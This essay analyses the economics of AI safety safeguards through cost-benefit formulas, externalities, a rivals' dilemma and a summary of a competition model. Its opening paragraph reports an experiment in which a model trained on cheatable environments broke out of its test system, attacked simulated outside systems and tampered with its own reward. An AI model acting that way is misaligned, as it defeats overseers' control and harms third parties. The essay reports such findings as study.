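Anthropic later tested what happens without this kind of care by deliberately training a large model on 80 real environments that a model could cheat in. In simulations, the model broke out of its test system, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did nothing comparable. During its month-long freeze in April, the company had flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix for problems that included cheating and broken tasks. Repairing a broken task plausibly makes a model both safer and more capable, although Anthropic didn't measure the gain in capability.

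The value of other safeguards depends on the customer. A bank that lets an agent work in its accounts would pay extra for one that never exceeds its permissions. A student who wants a website finished by midnight may find the same agent's questions a nuisance. Some safeguards, such as monitoring the developer's own training runs or blocking a biologist's question, don't give the paying customer a better answer, so the developer has to justify them by the losses they prevent.

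### A rule for deciding on a safeguard

A safeguard pays for a developer when

$$\underbrace{\Delta D}_{\text{added demand}} + \underbrace{\Delta p\,L}_{\text{avoided expected loss}} \;>\; \underbrace{\ell V}_{\text{lost value}} + \underbrace{F}_{\text{fixed cost}}$$

All amounts are for one year. ΔD is the profit from customers who buy only because the safeguard exists. Δp is how much the safeguard reduces the chance of a serious incident, and L is what that incident would cost the company in lawsuits, lost customers and closed markets. V is the value of the service, and ℓ is the share of that value lost to refusals, delays and reduced capability. F is the company's fixed costs, such as staff and training, which don't depend on the number of users.

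Suppose a service is worth $10 billion a year. A new filter would destroy 1% of that value, or $100 million, and cost another $50 million to build and run. It would also halve the chance of an incident that costs the company $2 billion, from 10% to 5%, which reduces the expected loss by $100 million. If the filter attracts no customers, its $150 million cost exceeds its $100 million benefit, and the company leaves it out.

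Small changes can reverse the decision. The filter would be worth its cost if it also brought in $60 million of business from cautious employers, or if better engineering cut the lost value from 1% to 0.4%, which would lower the total cost to $90 million. This is one reason developers work on reducing false positives after a launch. A more accurate filter also serves customers better.

Δp is the number a company knows least about, and experience reveals it slowly. A company with a 10% yearly chance of an incident has about a 35% chance of getting through ten years without one, and at 5% a year the chance is about 60%. Ten years without an incident would therefore be only weak evidence that the filter had worked, and models change far too quickly for anyone to wait that long. So two honest managers could choose different values for Δp and reach opposite decisions.

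### Harm to people outside the company

Suppose the same incident would also do $3 billion of harm to people who have no dealings with the company, such as patients of a hospital that an attacker shuts down. The filter then avoids 5% of the $5 billion total, or $250 million, at a cost of $150 million. Society gains from the filter, though the company would lose money on it. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and it is the usual reason for regulating polluters.

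| | Benefit | Cost | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own accounts | $100 million | $150 million | No |
| With harm to others counted | $250 million | $150 million | Yes |
| With users' own losses counted too | $250 million | $250 million | Break-even |

The last row is included because users can get more value from a service than they pay for it. If the company earns the $10 billion and users gain another $10 billion beyond what they pay, destroying 1% of the service costs users a further $100 million. Counting the victims of an attack but not the researchers who lose their assistant would overstate the net benefit of every filter.

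Leaving that extra loss aside, the filter benefits society if it cuts the chance of an incident by more than 3 percentage points, but it benefits the company only if the cut is more than 7.5 points. If the cut is between those two figures, a company that follows its own interest will go without the filter even though society would be better off with it. A law could close this gap by making the company pay for the $3 billion of harm.

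Liability works less well for a small company. A firm worth $100 million can lose at most $100 million, even if it owes $5 billion in damages. Its avoided loss from the same filter is therefore at most 5% of that, or $5 million, however much damage its model could do. Regulators who worry about this may prefer to require the filter in advance.

### Why rivals wait for one another

Competition can stop a company from adopting a safeguard even when all companies would profit if they all adopted it. Suppose the filter costs each of two equal companies $150 million and now prevents $200 million of private losses for each. If both adopt it, each gains $50 million. But if only one does, it loses business worth $200 million to its rival, which refuses fewer requests.

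| | Rival adopts | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts | +$50 million | −$150 million |
| Company doesn't | +$200 million | 0 |

Each company does better by leaving the filter out, whatever the other decides. Both then end up with nothing, when each could have had $50 million if both had included it. A promise isn't enough, because a company that breaks it while its rival keeps it gains $200 million. This is why Anthropic, in the post that disclosed its own pauses, called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pace of development across the industry.

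Events in 2026 suggest that developers face real pressure to ship but don't always give in to it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the day Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5, when the incentive to ship was very strong. In August, days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. By the end of the month, Anthropic was reporting pauses too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that how long such efforts last will depend partly on market pressure.

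Both companies were reportedly preparing for stock market listings that could value them at a trillion dollars (Fortune, 2026). Investors want growth, which could discourage caution. But a serious incident just before a listing would cost far more than the same incident at another time, which raises L and makes caution more profitable.

### A model in which safety lets newcomers in

Large companies may face stricter demands than small ones. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, give two reasons. Some rules apply only to models trained with a lot of computing power, and a company with hundreds of millions of users is more likely to have its failures found and reported. They built a mathematical model of how this affects competition.

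In it, an established company and a newcomer each train a linear regression, a simple statistical model, on a set of examples. Each example has one answer that is best for performance and another that is best for safety. Each company labels a fraction α of its examples with the performance answer and the rest with the safety answer. Customers go to whichever model performs better, but a company's reputation suffers if its safety violation exceeds its limit τ.

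Let L* be the average squared difference between the two kinds of answer. With unlimited data, the established company's model has a performance loss of (1−α)²L* and a safety violation of α²L*. It raises α until the violation reaches its limit τ, which leaves a performance loss of

$$G = \big(\sqrt{L^*}-\sqrt{\tau}\big)^2$$

More data can't reduce this loss, because it comes from the safety answers the company had to include. A newcomer with no safety limit uses only performance answers, and its loss falls towards zero in proportion to N^(−ν), where N is the amount of data and ν is the rate of improvement. It catches up once

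$$N \;\propto\; G^{-1/\nu}$$

It needs only a finite amount of data, even though its competitor has an infinite supply. Setting ν to 0.34, an estimate for language models that Jagadeesan and colleagues use, and L* to 1 gives these figures. The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios matter.

| Established company's safety limit (τ) | Share of performance answers (α) | Its performance loss | Data the newcomer needs |
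|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 (loose) | 90% | 0.01 | 760,000 |
| 0.64 | 80% | 0.04 | 13,000 |
| 0.49 (strict) | 70% | 0.09 | 1,200 |

Tightening the limit from 0.81 to 0.49 cuts the newcomer's requirement by a factor of more than 600. This advantage shrinks as the safe answer gets closer to the best-performing one.

When the established company's data is limited, the newcomer's advantage depends on how much data the established company has. If it has little, the newcomer needs about as much. Over a middle range, which Jagadeesan and colleagues warn is fairly narrow, a tenfold increase in the established company's data raises the newcomer's requirement only 5.6-fold. Beyond that range, increases in the established company's data hardly raise the requirement.

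Newcomers with a safety limit of their own can still enter the market if that limit is looser than their rival's. But they need much more data as the two limits get closer. Halving the gap multiplies the data needed by about 8 at first and by about 15 when the gap is smaller. In this model, a regulator who holds every company to the same standard would therefore protect the largest, while exempting small companies would help them compete by selling less safe chatbots.

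The result rests on assumptions that the rest of the evidence doesn't fully support. The model assumes that safety always reduces performance, so the alignment tax can't be negative. It also assumes that customers never choose a product because it is safer, and that newcomers lack only data. It leaves out fixed compliance costs, which can reverse the advantage. A $50 million testing programme costs 0.5% of the value of a $10 billion service but half the value of a $100 million one, so a rule requiring expensive procedures from everyone could keep newcomers out even if its safety standard were easy to meet.
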